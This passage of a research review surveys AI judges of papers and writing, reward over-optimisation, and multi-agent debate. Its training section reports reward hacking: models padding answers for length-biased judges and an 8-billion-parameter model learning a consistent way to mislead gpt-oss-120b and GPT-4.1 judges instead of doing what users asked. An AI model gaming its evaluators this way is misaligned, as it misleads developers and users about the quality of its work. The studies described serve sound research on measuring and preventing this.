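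Akella and colleagues also measured disruption, which is whether later work cites a paper instead of its predecessors or alongside them. Human reviewers tended to give slightly lower scores to more disruptive papers (−0.09), and the model showed this tendency more strongly (−0.21). If this holds elsewhere, replacing human reviewers with such a model would worsen an existing bias against disruptive papers.

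A better judge would be especially useful for papers that reviewers wrongly turn down. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, trained a small model on peer reviews and then on the citations of accepted papers. For a paper with c citations and a model rating of r, the reward was

R = 10 − 1.8 × |r − min(10, c/5)|

plus 4 points if the paper had more than 150 citations and the model had rated it 7 or higher. They tested the model on 2,365 papers that conferences had rejected and that later appeared elsewhere.

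The model's ratings correlated with later citations at 0.612. Rasool and colleagues emphasize a higher correlation of 0.776, against 0.492 for human reviewers, but it covers only the 1,000 papers that later received the most citations. No editor could have identified those papers in advance. Simple statistical methods using features such as topic, year, venue and authorship reached 0.53 on the same papers, so beating the reviewers required little insight into the research.

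The practical gain was also smaller than the correlations suggest. Of the 211 rejected papers that later had at least 29 citations, the model rated about 20 at 7 or higher, while the human reviewers rated about three that high. The model still missed about nine in ten. Rasool and colleagues suggest it only as an optional signal for editors. They concede that training and testing on citations is circular, and that the base model may already have been trained on some of the papers.

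The reward is also not adjusted for a paper's age or field. A paper with four citations has a target rating of 0.8 whether it is dull, only a few months old or far ahead of its time.

### Recognition that comes late

Some papers are ahead of their time. In *Bias against novelty in science* (2016, published in a journal in 2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan followed about a million articles published in 2001 for 14 years. They measured novelty by whether an article's reference list combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, giving more weight to combinations of journals from distant fields. Only 11% of articles made any new combination, and the researchers called an article highly novel if it scored in the top 1% of its field.

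Over the 14 years, highly novel papers had 40% higher odds than comparable ordinary papers of becoming one of the 1% most cited in their field. In the first three years, however, they were less likely to be among the most cited, and they became more likely only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show a significant advantage. Novel papers' advantage came mainly from citations in other fields, whose researchers may take longer to find them.

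All the short citation windows in this section end before that turning point. Jiang's window was 30 months and Huang and Zhou's was 17. Tong and colleagues tested their judge on papers from 2025 using citations up to July 2026, so those papers had between 7 and 19 months to collect citations. Jiang's negative correlation with novelty is therefore roughly what one would expect this early, even if some of the novel ideas were excellent. The comparison is loose, since an unusual reference list is not the same as an idea that a model rates as original, and many ideas that sound original never prove useful.

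A citation count after two years is therefore early feedback too. It arrives later than a judge's score and reflects the views of many more people, but it still mostly measures a paper's initial reception, so a model trained on it learns to predict that reception. A judge trained only on papers with 20 years of citations would avoid this problem, but its training examples would be out of date, as they would be for any forecaster of research that takes decades to assess.

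For some papers even 20 years is too short. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, studied 22 million papers, looking for those that went almost unnoticed for a long time and then became highly cited. Suppose that a paper's yearly citations peak at c_m in year t_m after publication. Draw a straight line from its first year's count, c_0, to that peak, and let ℓ_t be the height of the line in year t:

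ℓ_t = c_0 + (c_m − c_0) × t / t_m

If c_t is the actual number of citations in year t, the paper's beauty coefficient is the sum, over the years from 0 to t_m, of

(ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t)

A paper whose citations rise steadily along the line scores 0. A paper with no citations for ten years and then 20 in year ten scores 2 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 90, which would put it in the top 1%.

Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a basic tool of statistics, scores 3,978, and its citations took off in 2002. Citations of a 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete did not take off until 1994, so a famous author does not guarantee early citations.

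How common late recognition is depends on where one draws the line. Ke and colleagues found a continuous range with no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties, and argue that late recognition is not exceptional, though the great majority of papers in their study have low scores. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) describes late recognition as fairly rare and notes that many well-cited papers receive most of their credit within three to five years. Early citation counts are probably a reasonable guide to the typical paper but a poor guide to the exceptions, which include some especially valuable papers.

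### What citations leave out

Several of these late successes depended on later work in other fields. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of friendships within a small social group went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until network researchers needed a standard example for testing their methods and adopted his data. Citations of a 1958 method for making graphite oxide rose sharply around 2007, soon after physicists isolated graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon that chemists can make from graphite oxide. Ke and colleagues found that for about 80% of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines.

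No reviewer in 1977 could have seen this value in Zachary's paper, because the field that needed his data hardly existed. The software in the earlier example is a similar case on a shorter timescale. Citations can eventually reflect such value, which is an advantage over any score a judge gives when a paper is new.

Citations reflect only some kinds of use. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated two beauty coefficients for each paper, one from citations in other papers and one from citations in patents. The beauty coefficient measures delayed recognition. The two sets of coefficients had a rank correlation of only 0.09, so the papers that scientists discovered late were mostly not the ones that inventors discovered late.

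Models can predict patent citations to some extent. Tao, Thelwall and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?*, had GPT-5-mini score 107,615 biotechnology papers from 1980 to 2015. The correlation between its scores and patent citations ranged from 0.494 in pharmacology to 0.059 in business and management. The scores were better at picking out a small group of highly cited papers than at ranking the rest. As with GPT-5.4, some of this predictive ability could be memory, because the model learned from text written long after most of these papers had been put to use.

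Even a complete record of use would not show how much difference a paper made. If two laboratories publish the same method in the same month, later researchers may cite both papers, although either one would have given them the method.

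## Writing and alignment research trained against a model judge

A small error in a judge can do much more damage when developers train a model on the judge's scores than when the judge ranks finished papers once. During training, the scores change what the model writes next, and the judge then scores the new writing.

### How a small bias grows

A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same request, and the judge scores each one, either directly or by comparing pairs. Training then compares each score r_i with the rest of the group:

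A_i = (r_i − average score) / (standard deviation of the scores)

A_i is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The model then generates a new group of answers.

Suppose a model writes four equally good answers, one of which has an unnecessary extra paragraph. The judge has a slight bias toward long answers and gives scores of 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1. Using these scores to pick an answer would do no harm, since all four are equally good. But GRPO computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the mean score and dividing by the standard deviation, which is only 0.043 here, so the padded answer gets an advantage of about 1.7. It would have the same advantage if it had scored 8.0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. Some variants of GRPO leave out the division, so training favors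 the padded answer less strongly, but still favors it.

Now suppose that 10% of the model's answers are padded at the start, and that each update multiplies the odds of padding by 1.1. After n updates, the odds are

1.1^n / 9

If padding makes an answer 0.2 points worse for the reader but the judge's preference for length adds 0.3, the padded answer scores 0.1 higher. About half the answers are padded after 23 updates, 90% after 46 and 99.9% after 100. Over those 100 updates, the average score rises by 0.09 while average quality falls by 0.18. The model may then start adding a second paragraph.

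Confident wording can spread in the same way. In a research proposal, writing that a classifier "will" detect dishonest answers takes no more effort than writing that it "may". The essay scores described earlier rose without any training, but training changes the model's weights, so the effect carries over to later requests.

### Order, length and style

Judges have several known biases, and some are easier for a model to exploit than others. Baig and colleagues found an effect of order with research proposals. This effect makes scores noisy, but the model can't exploit it if developers vary the order. Developers can also get each judgement in both orders and average the results.

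Length and style are more dangerous because the writer controls them. *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* (Sui and Hooi, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a model trained on its own judgements, and its answers grew from about 1,000 characters to 2,500. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested a widely available judge on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The judge chose correctly 97.4% of the time when the better answer had the more elaborate style, but only 85.1% of the time when it was the plainer one, an error rate almost six times as high.

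A judge's preference for its own style is harder to measure, since a model that writes to certain standards may reasonably judge by them too. Using the same model to write and to judge doesn't always inflate the scores, as the essay experiment showed with a fresh copy of GPT-3.5.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means training against a score past the point where the quality it stands for stops improving. Developers had often seen this happen, but measuring it carefully would have taken too many human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter language model adapted to output a score. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised answers against a smaller model, the proxy, and scored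 the results with the gold model.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence K, which increases as the model's choice of words moves away from where it started. With d = √K, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) when they picked the best of n answers

R(d) = d(α − β log d) when they used reinforcement learning

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly the proxy stops being useful. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues worked out this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per request, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak gold score.

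Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any rise in the score would then be real, so true quality would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. The proxy must have been overrating particular kinds of answer, and training pushed the model towards them. Penalising the model for moving far from its starting point, a common precaution, had about the same effect in these experiments as stopping early.

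More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the limit on the gain by only about 41%. Optimising beyond K ≈ log M risks making the answers worse. The formula fitted their experiments closely, but their standard of quality was again a model, this time with 70 billion parameters.

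### When the stronger judge is misled too

A larger model is a useful standard only if training can't mislead it as well. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, trained three small models against those judges, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

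Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately. Most models trained against these judges eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b didn't prevent it either, although they raised one judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100. A judge can evidently do well on a fixed set of answers and still be a poor guide for training, which produces answers unlike those in the set.

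Other judges learned to reason before scoring from examples of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Models trained against these judges also received steadily higher scores from gpt-oss-120b. But when Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of these models, they found that it had learned a consistent way of misleading the judge instead of doing what users had asked.

The same tactic worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, in a popular benchmark with different requests and a different format. The model, which has 8 billion parameters, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash on about 90% of the creative writing tasks and ranked above the much stronger Gemini 2.5. Warning gpt-oss-120b about the tactic in its instructions didn't solve the problem. Both judges date from 2025, and newer ones may resist this tactic, though further training might produce another. Still, a second model judge is not a safe outcome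 measure on its own, even if it comes from a different family and played no part in training.

Another approach is to change training so the model is less likely to exploit the judge's errors. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the score, where a small change such as different formatting makes a wrong answer score highly. They therefore penalise large gradients, which steers training towards regions where the score changes gradually. In one experiment, they trained a small model on grade-school maths using a judge that had the correct answers. The model's true performance collapsed without the penalty and improved with it.

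An answer key can confirm that improvement. But Ackermann and colleagues don't show that their method avoids broad regions where the judge is consistently wrong. A judge's steady preference for longer answers could create such a region.

### Fresh expert comments during training

If a proxy is reliable only for a while, developers can stop when it fails and consult an expert again. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, May 2026) tested this on creative writing and alignment research. The "expert" was a stronger language model, standing in for a person who could judge the work well but didn't have time to judge all of it.

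For creative writing, the small open model Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words on short topics, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 critiqued each story in detail and scored it out of 100. For alignment research, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a project proposal and had to plan the best first experiment that one researcher could complete in about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 graded these plans, with 50 for a plan that a typical alignment researcher might write and 100 for one worthy of a world-class researcher.

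Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores. With around 100,000 gradings, this raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They used these gains as the standard for cheaper methods:

share recovered = (gain with the cheaper method) / (gain from direct training)

The cheapest method used another copy of the small model as the judge, with the expert's instructions. This proxy helped at first, but the expert's scores began to fall within a few hundred training steps. At its peak, the method had recovered 8% of the gain for stories and 39% for research plans.

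To do better, Ye and Benton updated the proxy as training went on. In one version, the process had four steps:

1. Train the model against the proxy for 50 steps.
2. Have the expert grade about 100 new answers.
3. If the expert's average score has clearly fallen, stop and collect expert comments on the model's current answers.
4. Use the comments to rewrite the proxy's instructions, then continue training.

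In another version, they fine-tuned the proxy at regular intervals on the expert's written gradings. The table shows how much of the gain each method recovered and how many fewer expert gradings it needed than direct training.

| Proxy | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, no updates | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric rewritten from expert comments | up to 35%, about 50 times fewer | about 35%, about 30 times fewer |
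| Fine-tuned on expert gradings | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |

With more gradings, fine-tuning also recovered the full gain for stories, though it then saved only two-thirds of the gradings that direct training needed. Rewriting the rubric was much less successful. Nearly all its benefit for stories came from the first update, and for research plans it did no better than leaving the proxy unchanged. This version used most of its expert gradings to choose between proxies and check for over-optimisation.

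The expert's written comments were more useful than its scores for training the proxy. A proxy trained only to predict the scores became unreliable within 200 steps of each update, even with as much data as the most successful fine-tuned version. A proxy trained on the comments alone did as well as one trained on both. This is encouraging for work with human experts, who may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to give it a precise score.

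The comments also had to cover stories the model wrote as training progressed. Ye and Benton restarted Qwen3-8B's training with proxies from different stages. The first proxy, which had seen only the untrained model's stories, did not recover the full gain. Later proxies had also learned from comments on the trained model's stories, and they did recover it.

A proxy's agreement with the expert before training only partly predicts how well training will work. In a simplified calculation, training helps as long as the proxy's advantages are positively correlated with the expert's scores. In practice, the expert's scores sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive, and the calculation usually predicted too much improvement. Ye and Benton suggest that sudden failures, such as incoherent or very long answers, may be one reason.

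Claude Opus's grades are the only measure of these gains. Recovering 100% means that the alternative to direct training scored as well with Opus as direct training did, and the results of Liu and colleagues show how misleading such a measure can be. Opus may also be a weak substitute for alignment researchers, since even a newer model often disagreed with the safety researchers in the test by Baig and colleagues. Opus also graded the quality of the plans, not the results of the experiments. When training directly on Opus's scores went on too long, the outputs lost their variety, so Ye and Benton stopped it by hand.

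A human expert grading research plans would still have a lot to read. Even the smaller fine-tuning run used 3,000 gradings before training began and another 1,500 at each update. At half an hour per plan, one researcher would need more than a year of full-time work to do the first 4,500.

### Training the critic and the judge as well

Some developers hope to do without the expert by improving the judge inside the training loop. Sui and Hooi reward criticism that helps others improve. In their method, CoNL, four copies of one model each answer a question, then privately rank the answers and criticise them. Each copy revises its answer, and all four rank the results again. A statistical model turns the rankings into a score V for each answer. The reward for critic i is the sum, over every copy k that it criticised, of

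max(0, V_k after revision − V_k before revision)

In one example, a critic found a counting error, and the corrected answer's score rose from 0.43 to 0.71, which earned the critic 0.28. Another critic attacked a correct proof with a bad argument. The proof's score fell from 0.82 to 0.80, so the critic earned nothing. The copies also earn rewards for answers that the group ranks highly and for agreeing with the majority in the final ranking. They earn no reward for the first ranking, so a copy gains nothing by marking answers down early to make later improvements look larger.

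CoNL worked well on problems with answer keys, which Sui and Hooi used for testing but not for rewards. On a set of difficult maths problems, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 70.5% to 87.1%, compared with 78.8% for training that treated the majority's answer as correct. After criticism, the model corrected 82% of its wrong answers on these problems and changed only 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. On a harder contest, those figures were 41% and 9%.

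No model judged these gains, so they are more convincing than most results in this area. But maths may suit the method unusually well, because a counting error is an error however the copies rate it. In writing tasks, if all four copies rate confident prose highly, a critic can earn a reward by telling another copy to sound more confident. The scores are also relative, so an answer's score can rise simply because the other answers got worse. A later version of *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* also reports gains on creative writing, health advice and research planning, but these tasks have no answer key, so the gains depend on somebody's judgement of the work.

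J-Zero, from August 2026, trains the judge along with the writer. A model called the Challenger invents requests that the writer handles badly, and the writer learns to get higher scores from the judge. The judge then learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how it was made. In half the pairs, the writer's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, since only the writer has practised answering. In the other half, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks counts as better than one written in a single attempt.

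To check these labels, Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 which answer was better. It chose the writer's answer over the Challenger's 88% of the time at first and about 66% later. It chose the assembled answer only 21% of the time in the first round, and less than half the time until the fourth round. Many of the judge's early training labels were therefore probably wrong, though the assembled answers later won 70% to 80% of comparisons.

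Over ten rounds in which the judge was also updated, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on three benchmarks of open-ended tasks, including creative writing, rose from 9.6 to 20.8. With a fixed judge, the score reached only 16.4 and stopped improving after about three rounds. The updated judge also became less biased towards elaborate style. Its accuracy on pairs where the better answer was plainer rose from 85.1% to 89.9%.

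Other models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B, produced all the open-ended scores. J-Zero also raised the average on maths, reasoning and instruction-following tests from 44.9 to 54.4. Answer keys and fixed rules can largely confirm that gain, but it doesn't measure how much better the model's stories became. With a Llama model as the writer, the open-ended average barely changed, from 17.0 to 17.3. The judge started as an existing reward model that had already learned from a large collection of preferences.

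### Giving the judge a reference answer

A judge may also do better with an example of a good answer. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested 11 judges with reference answers from GPT-4o. Average agreement with human preferences was 72.3% with a standard prompt, 74.0% when the reference was simply added to that prompt, and 79.1% when the prompt also explained how to use the reference. This is good evidence that references improve judging, because the preferences came from people.

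The evidence for better training is weaker. Shi and colleagues first taught a small Llama model to imitate answers by DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. The small model then judged its own answers and trained on the resulting preferences. On one benchmark, scored by GPT-4 models, it got 53.9 after imitation. Its score rose to 67.5 when it judged without references and to 73.1 when it judged with DeepSeek-V3's answers as references.

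In a second model, references helped much more with coding and maths than with creative tasks, probably because two correct solutions have more in common than two good stories. References also can't make up for a judge that is easy to mislead, since the maths judge was misled even when it had the correct answers. For a research plan, the reference would be only one model's guess at a good plan. The instructions that worked best told the judge to discourage material that went beyond the reference, so a judge following them might mark down a plan for containing a better idea.

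## Reports on economics papers from one model and from several in debate

Another way to improve model feedback is to have several models discuss a piece of work before commenting on it, since each can, in principle, catch something the others missed. But most tests of multi-agent debate have used questions with known answers, and their results may not carry over to work without them. Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, tried debate on academic papers and had the papers' authors rank the comments.

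### What the authors preferred

The July 2026 experiment covered 44 meta-analyses in economics. A meta-analysis combines the results of many earlier studies, for example to estimate how minimum wages affect employment. For each paper, Havranek and Irsova, both of Charles University in Prague, compared three AI reports. A leading model wrote one in a single pass, without any discussion. The other two came from mad-research and paper-workshop, debate tools that Havranek and Irsova had built. Each paper's authors ranked the three reports by how useful they were for improving it, without knowing which report came from which tool.

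All the reports followed the same template and were the same length, so a tool couldn't win by writing more. The same people ranked all three reports on a given paper, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether some authors are more generous than others. Havranek and Irsova also registered their plan in advance and expected their own tools to win.

On average, authors ranked the single pass 0.66 places above mad-research (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95). Because the three ranks add up to 6, these differences imply average ranks of about 1.59 for the single pass, 2.16 for paper-workshop and 2.25 for mad-research, if there were no ties. Random ranking would give each an average of 2, so the authors were far from unanimous. Still, they liked paper-workshop's reports less than the single pass's, even though paper-workshop used roughly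 thirty times as many tokens.

Havranek and Irsova tested only two debate tools on one kind of paper, and someone may build a better tool. Their result still counts against the view that more discussion reliably produces better comments.

### The referee's report and the AI judges

Some authors also recalled the report that a journal's expert reviewer had written on their paper. They usually ranked it first and never last. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked the journal reviewer's report last.

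The authors may have rated the referee's report slightly too favorably. They had probably already revised the paper in response to it, so they knew which of its comments had helped. The AI reports dealt with the finished paper, in which the referee's main complaints may no longer have applied. Authors may also be more likely to remember a report that they found useful. An AI judge, meanwhile, may mark a referee's report down as untidy or incomplete, because referees often write briefly and assume that the reader knows the field. These explanations could account for part of the disagreement, but they seem unlikely to explain nearly opposite rankings.

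Gemini, one of the judges, was not from the same family as any model that wrote the three AI reports. In the authors' place, it would have ranked paper-workshop first. A developer who relied on Gemini would have concluded that the extra tokens were worthwhile. Choosing a judge from a different family is a common precaution, but it would not have helped here. Havranek and Irsova take the reversal as a warning against using an AI judge in place of the author.

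The authors' opinions are also early feedback, since nobody measured whether the papers improved. Havranek and Irsova say that they measured perceived usefulness. An author may prefer a report that asks for little extra work, or dismiss a comment that would have exposed a serious mistake. Authors have some advantages over a model judge, because they know which data they could obtain and which analyses they have already tried. But the shoppers and students in earlier experiments also knew their own situations well, and they still misjudged the help they received.

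A result in *Discuss More, Comment Less* (October 2026) seems to favour discussion. In its system, RoundtableReview, several model reviewers with different roles discuss a machine-written paper and take a weighted vote. Papers reviewed this way scored higher than those of AI Scientist-v2, an automated research system, with all six combinations of writing model and judge. The advantage over a baseline that used the model GLM-5.2 was less consistent. Most of these scores came from language models and automated reviewers, the kind of judge that disagreed with the economists. The two studies also measured different things, since this one scored the resulting papers and the economics study asked authors about the comments.

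### Early results in favour of debate

Havranek and Irsova had good reason to expect their tools to perform best, because debate had already outperformed a majority vote on grade-school maths in the 2023 experiment by Du and colleagues.

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) used a more combative version. One model proposes an answer, a second has to disagree with it, and a third acts as judge. The method was meant to stop a model from defending a wrong answer it is confident in, as tends to happen in self-refinement. In one example, the question was how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The model first answered 3, the ratio of the circumferences, and kept that answer after reviewing its own work. In the debate, the opponent pointed out that the trip around the larger circle adds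 a turn, which gives the correct answer of 4.

On 200 questions with similar traps, GPT-3.5 got 26% right alone, 27.5% after reviewing its own work, 29.5% with a majority vote and 37% with debate. In the same experiment, the model also translated ambiguous Chinese sentences. It first translated one literally as "Eat up an enemy division", then changed this to "Eliminate an enemy division" after a debate. For sentences with an ambiguous word, professional translators rated the debated versions 3.78 out of 5, against 3.43 for self-refinement and 3.14 for the first attempt. The gains on two other kinds of ambiguity were smaller.

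The translations are some of the best early evidence for debate on written work, because people judged them and no vote was involved. But each sentence had a sensible meaning and a tempting wrong one, so an opponent only had to notice the wrong one. Most comments on a research paper are harder to sort into right and wrong.

Later tests were less favourable, even on questions with verifiable answers. In *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks and found that none consistently beat simpler methods that use a single agent (one copy of a model). Giving the debates more computation did not change this.

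### What a vote does and what discussion adds

Debates on questions with fixed answers usually end in a majority vote, so any gain could come from the discussion or just from asking several agents. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated these two effects in *Debate or Vote*.

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 0.6 probability of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

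10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.683

The vote has raised accuracy from 60% to 68.3% before any agent has read another's answer.

To see what discussion adds, Choi and colleagues treat an agent's belief as a tally of points. An agent with three points for the right answer and two for the wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. In each round, it reads everyone's latest answer, including its own, and adds one point for each. Let A be the agent's total points, p its belief in the right answer, n the number of answers it reads, and q the average belief of the agents who gave them. Its expected belief after the round is

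(Ap + nq) / (A + n)

If the agents are alike, q equals p, so the whole expression equals p. The agent's expected belief in the right answer therefore doesn't change in this round or any later one. A process like this is called a martingale. Another example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down but on average stays the same.

The table shows one round for the five agents, each starting with three points for the right answer and two for the wrong one.

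| Right answers in the first round | Probability | Each agent's belief after reading them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 |

The beliefs in the last column, weighted by probability, average 0.6, which is where the agents began. The agents become more confident in whichever answer the first round happened to favor, right or wrong. If they vote again after this round, the majority is right 66.7% of the time, slightly less often than before, because they have all read the same five answers and are now more likely to make the same mistake.

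Choi and colleagues compared debate and voting on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. A single copy averaged 72.0%. The five copies averaged 73.8% after two rounds of debate, 70.5% after five rounds, and 76.9% when they voted without debating. Voting's lead over two rounds of debate came entirely from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both averaged about 73%. This fits the theorem, which predicts that debate will add nothing on average rather than do much harm.

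The average accuracy of the agents in Choi and colleagues' experiments stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. The theorem's agents only count answers, which arguably builds in its conclusion, but the agents in the experiments were real models that read one another's arguments. One might expect a sound argument to persuade them more often than a faulty one, and in the problem about gems a muddled copy did adopt another copy's correct solution. In the experiments, though, agents moved away from right answers about as often as towards them. *Talk Isn’t Always Cheap* (2025) gives a similar diagnosis, that agents have neither the incentive nor the ability to resist reasoning that is persuasive but wrong.

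In another experiment, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to freeze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. Qwen2.5-7B then reached 82.9% accuracy after five rounds, well above the vote. Discussion evidently produced right answers, but the agents could not tell which ones to keep. When they used the majority's view instead of the answer key, accuracy was higher than in ordinary debate but no higher than with a simple vote.

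### When there is nothing to vote on

Voting works because the most common answer among independent agents is often the right one. But the most common comment on a paper may not be the most important. Suppose five agents read a meta-analysis. Three ask for a clearer introduction, and only one notices that the paper counts the same group of workers twice. A vote would keep the comment about the introduction and drop the one about double counting, which could change the paper's conclusions.

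Debate without fixed options therefore loses the vote, the step that produced most of its gains, so developers have to replace it. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a program for automated research that instead uses a synthesizer, an agent that merges the other agents' views. Before an experiment, an "Innovator" proposes risky hypotheses, a "Pragmatist" checks them against the available time and hardware, and a "Contrarian" looks for weaknesses. The synthesizer reduces their output to two to four hypotheses that an experiment could refute. A second panel, with an "Optimist", a "Skeptic" and a "Methodologist", discusses the results.

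This arrangement may be useful, particularly if the roles make the agents look for different problems. But the synthesizer is a single model that still has to judge which points matter without an answer key, and the debate was supposed to improve on that kind of judgement.

Several agents might also find more problems than one would. This advantage could have little effect in the economics experiment, because the reports had a common length and the debate tools had to choose among their comments. That seems fair, since an author has limited time and may find six good comments more useful than sixty comments of mixed quality.

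Choi and colleagues also tried debate on an open-ended task, summarising news articles. They scored each summary by how many words it shared with a reference summary. The best single agent scored 0.276, and the best agent after one, two and three rounds of debate scored 0.269, 0.277 and 0.283. On a second measure of overlap, three rounds of debate did slightly worse than the single agent. Overlap is a crude measure of a summary's quality, but neither measure showed a large gain from debate.

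The theorem may help explain why the debate tools failed to beat a single pass, but not why authors liked the debate reports less. Perhaps merging several views kept the comments that all the agents could accept and lost the more pointed ones. Agents in a debate may also put much of their effort into their disagreements with one another instead of into the paper. The authors' rankings alone cannot show which explanation is right.

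### Ways to make discussion help

Several papers from 2026 describe ways to break the theorem's assumptions. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents state their confidence from 0 to 10. If answers are weighted by confidence, and more confident agents are right more often, the expected belief in the right answer rises. For example, if 60% of answers are right, and agents give right answers an average confidence of 8 and wrong ones a 6, the right answers have two-thirds of the total weight instead of 60%.

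Models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained the agents to state their confidence accurately and to take account of each other's confidence. They also made the first round more varied by generating ten answers and keeping the five that differed most. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of debates in which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79% to 91%. With variety alone, the debate is still a martingale, but it has a better starting point. With both changes, two small models beat a majority vote on all six benchmarks, by between 0.2 and 6.2 percentage points.

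Using different models can also help, but it isn't enough on its own. For example, two agents might have five points each and beliefs of 0.8 and 0.4 in the right answer. After both read both answers, the formula above gives an expected belief of 0.74 for the stronger agent and 0.46 for the weaker one, so their average is still 0.6. Choi and colleagues extended their theorem to groups of different agents and found a group-level quantity that remains a martingale. The group improves only if the stronger agent has more influence than the weaker one.

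Results with unlike agents are mixed. Choi and colleagues gave copies of one model different roles, such as doctor, psychologist and programmer. On medical questions, two rounds of debate scored 84%, compared with 82% for a vote. On grade-school maths, with roles such as lawyer and economist, debate scored 80%, compared with 94% for a vote. Roles in a prompt are a weak substitute for different models, which may have learned different things. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) cites a mathematical analysis by Okawa from the same year in which differences among agents suppress a group's shared bias.

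Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, reconcile the theorem with an earlier analysis by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat a vote. That analysis assumes that at least one agent starts with an answer that fits the truth clearly better than the alternatives, so the others can recognise it. Yoa and colleagues therefore start a discussion only when it seems likely to help. A lead agent answers alone, then consults other agents one at a time if the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer suggest that it is unsure. This uses only about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent. The method needs a short final answer whose word probabilities it can check, and a ten-point report on a paper doesn't have one.

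The largest gains came from training models to debate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, had a model solve a maths problem several times, then showed it two of its solutions and asked for a final answer. The most successful version showed it solutions with the two most common answers, so it had to decide between them. Training rewarded correct answers before and after this comparison. After ordinary training on maths problems, five copies of Qwen3-8B averaged 54.2% by voting and 53.6% after a round of debate. After debate training, they averaged 56.7% and 61.6%.

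Liu and colleagues explain the gain by adding a term to the theorem for an agent's own assessment of the arguments. If that assessment favours the right answer more strongly than the agent's existing belief does, the agent's expected belief in the right answer rises. But the gains shrink with every round as the agents' answers become more alike. This fits their results on most of the maths tests, where accuracy rose for the first few rounds and then fell.

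These papers show that the theorem's limit applies to ordinary debate but not to all discussion. But the trained agents learned from answer keys, which showed when their confidence was justified or which of two solutions was correct. To train agents to discuss economics papers in this way, developers would need records of which comments had improved papers. Nobody in the economics experiment collected such records. A developer who had them could also use them to train a single reviewer.

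### Agents that fail together

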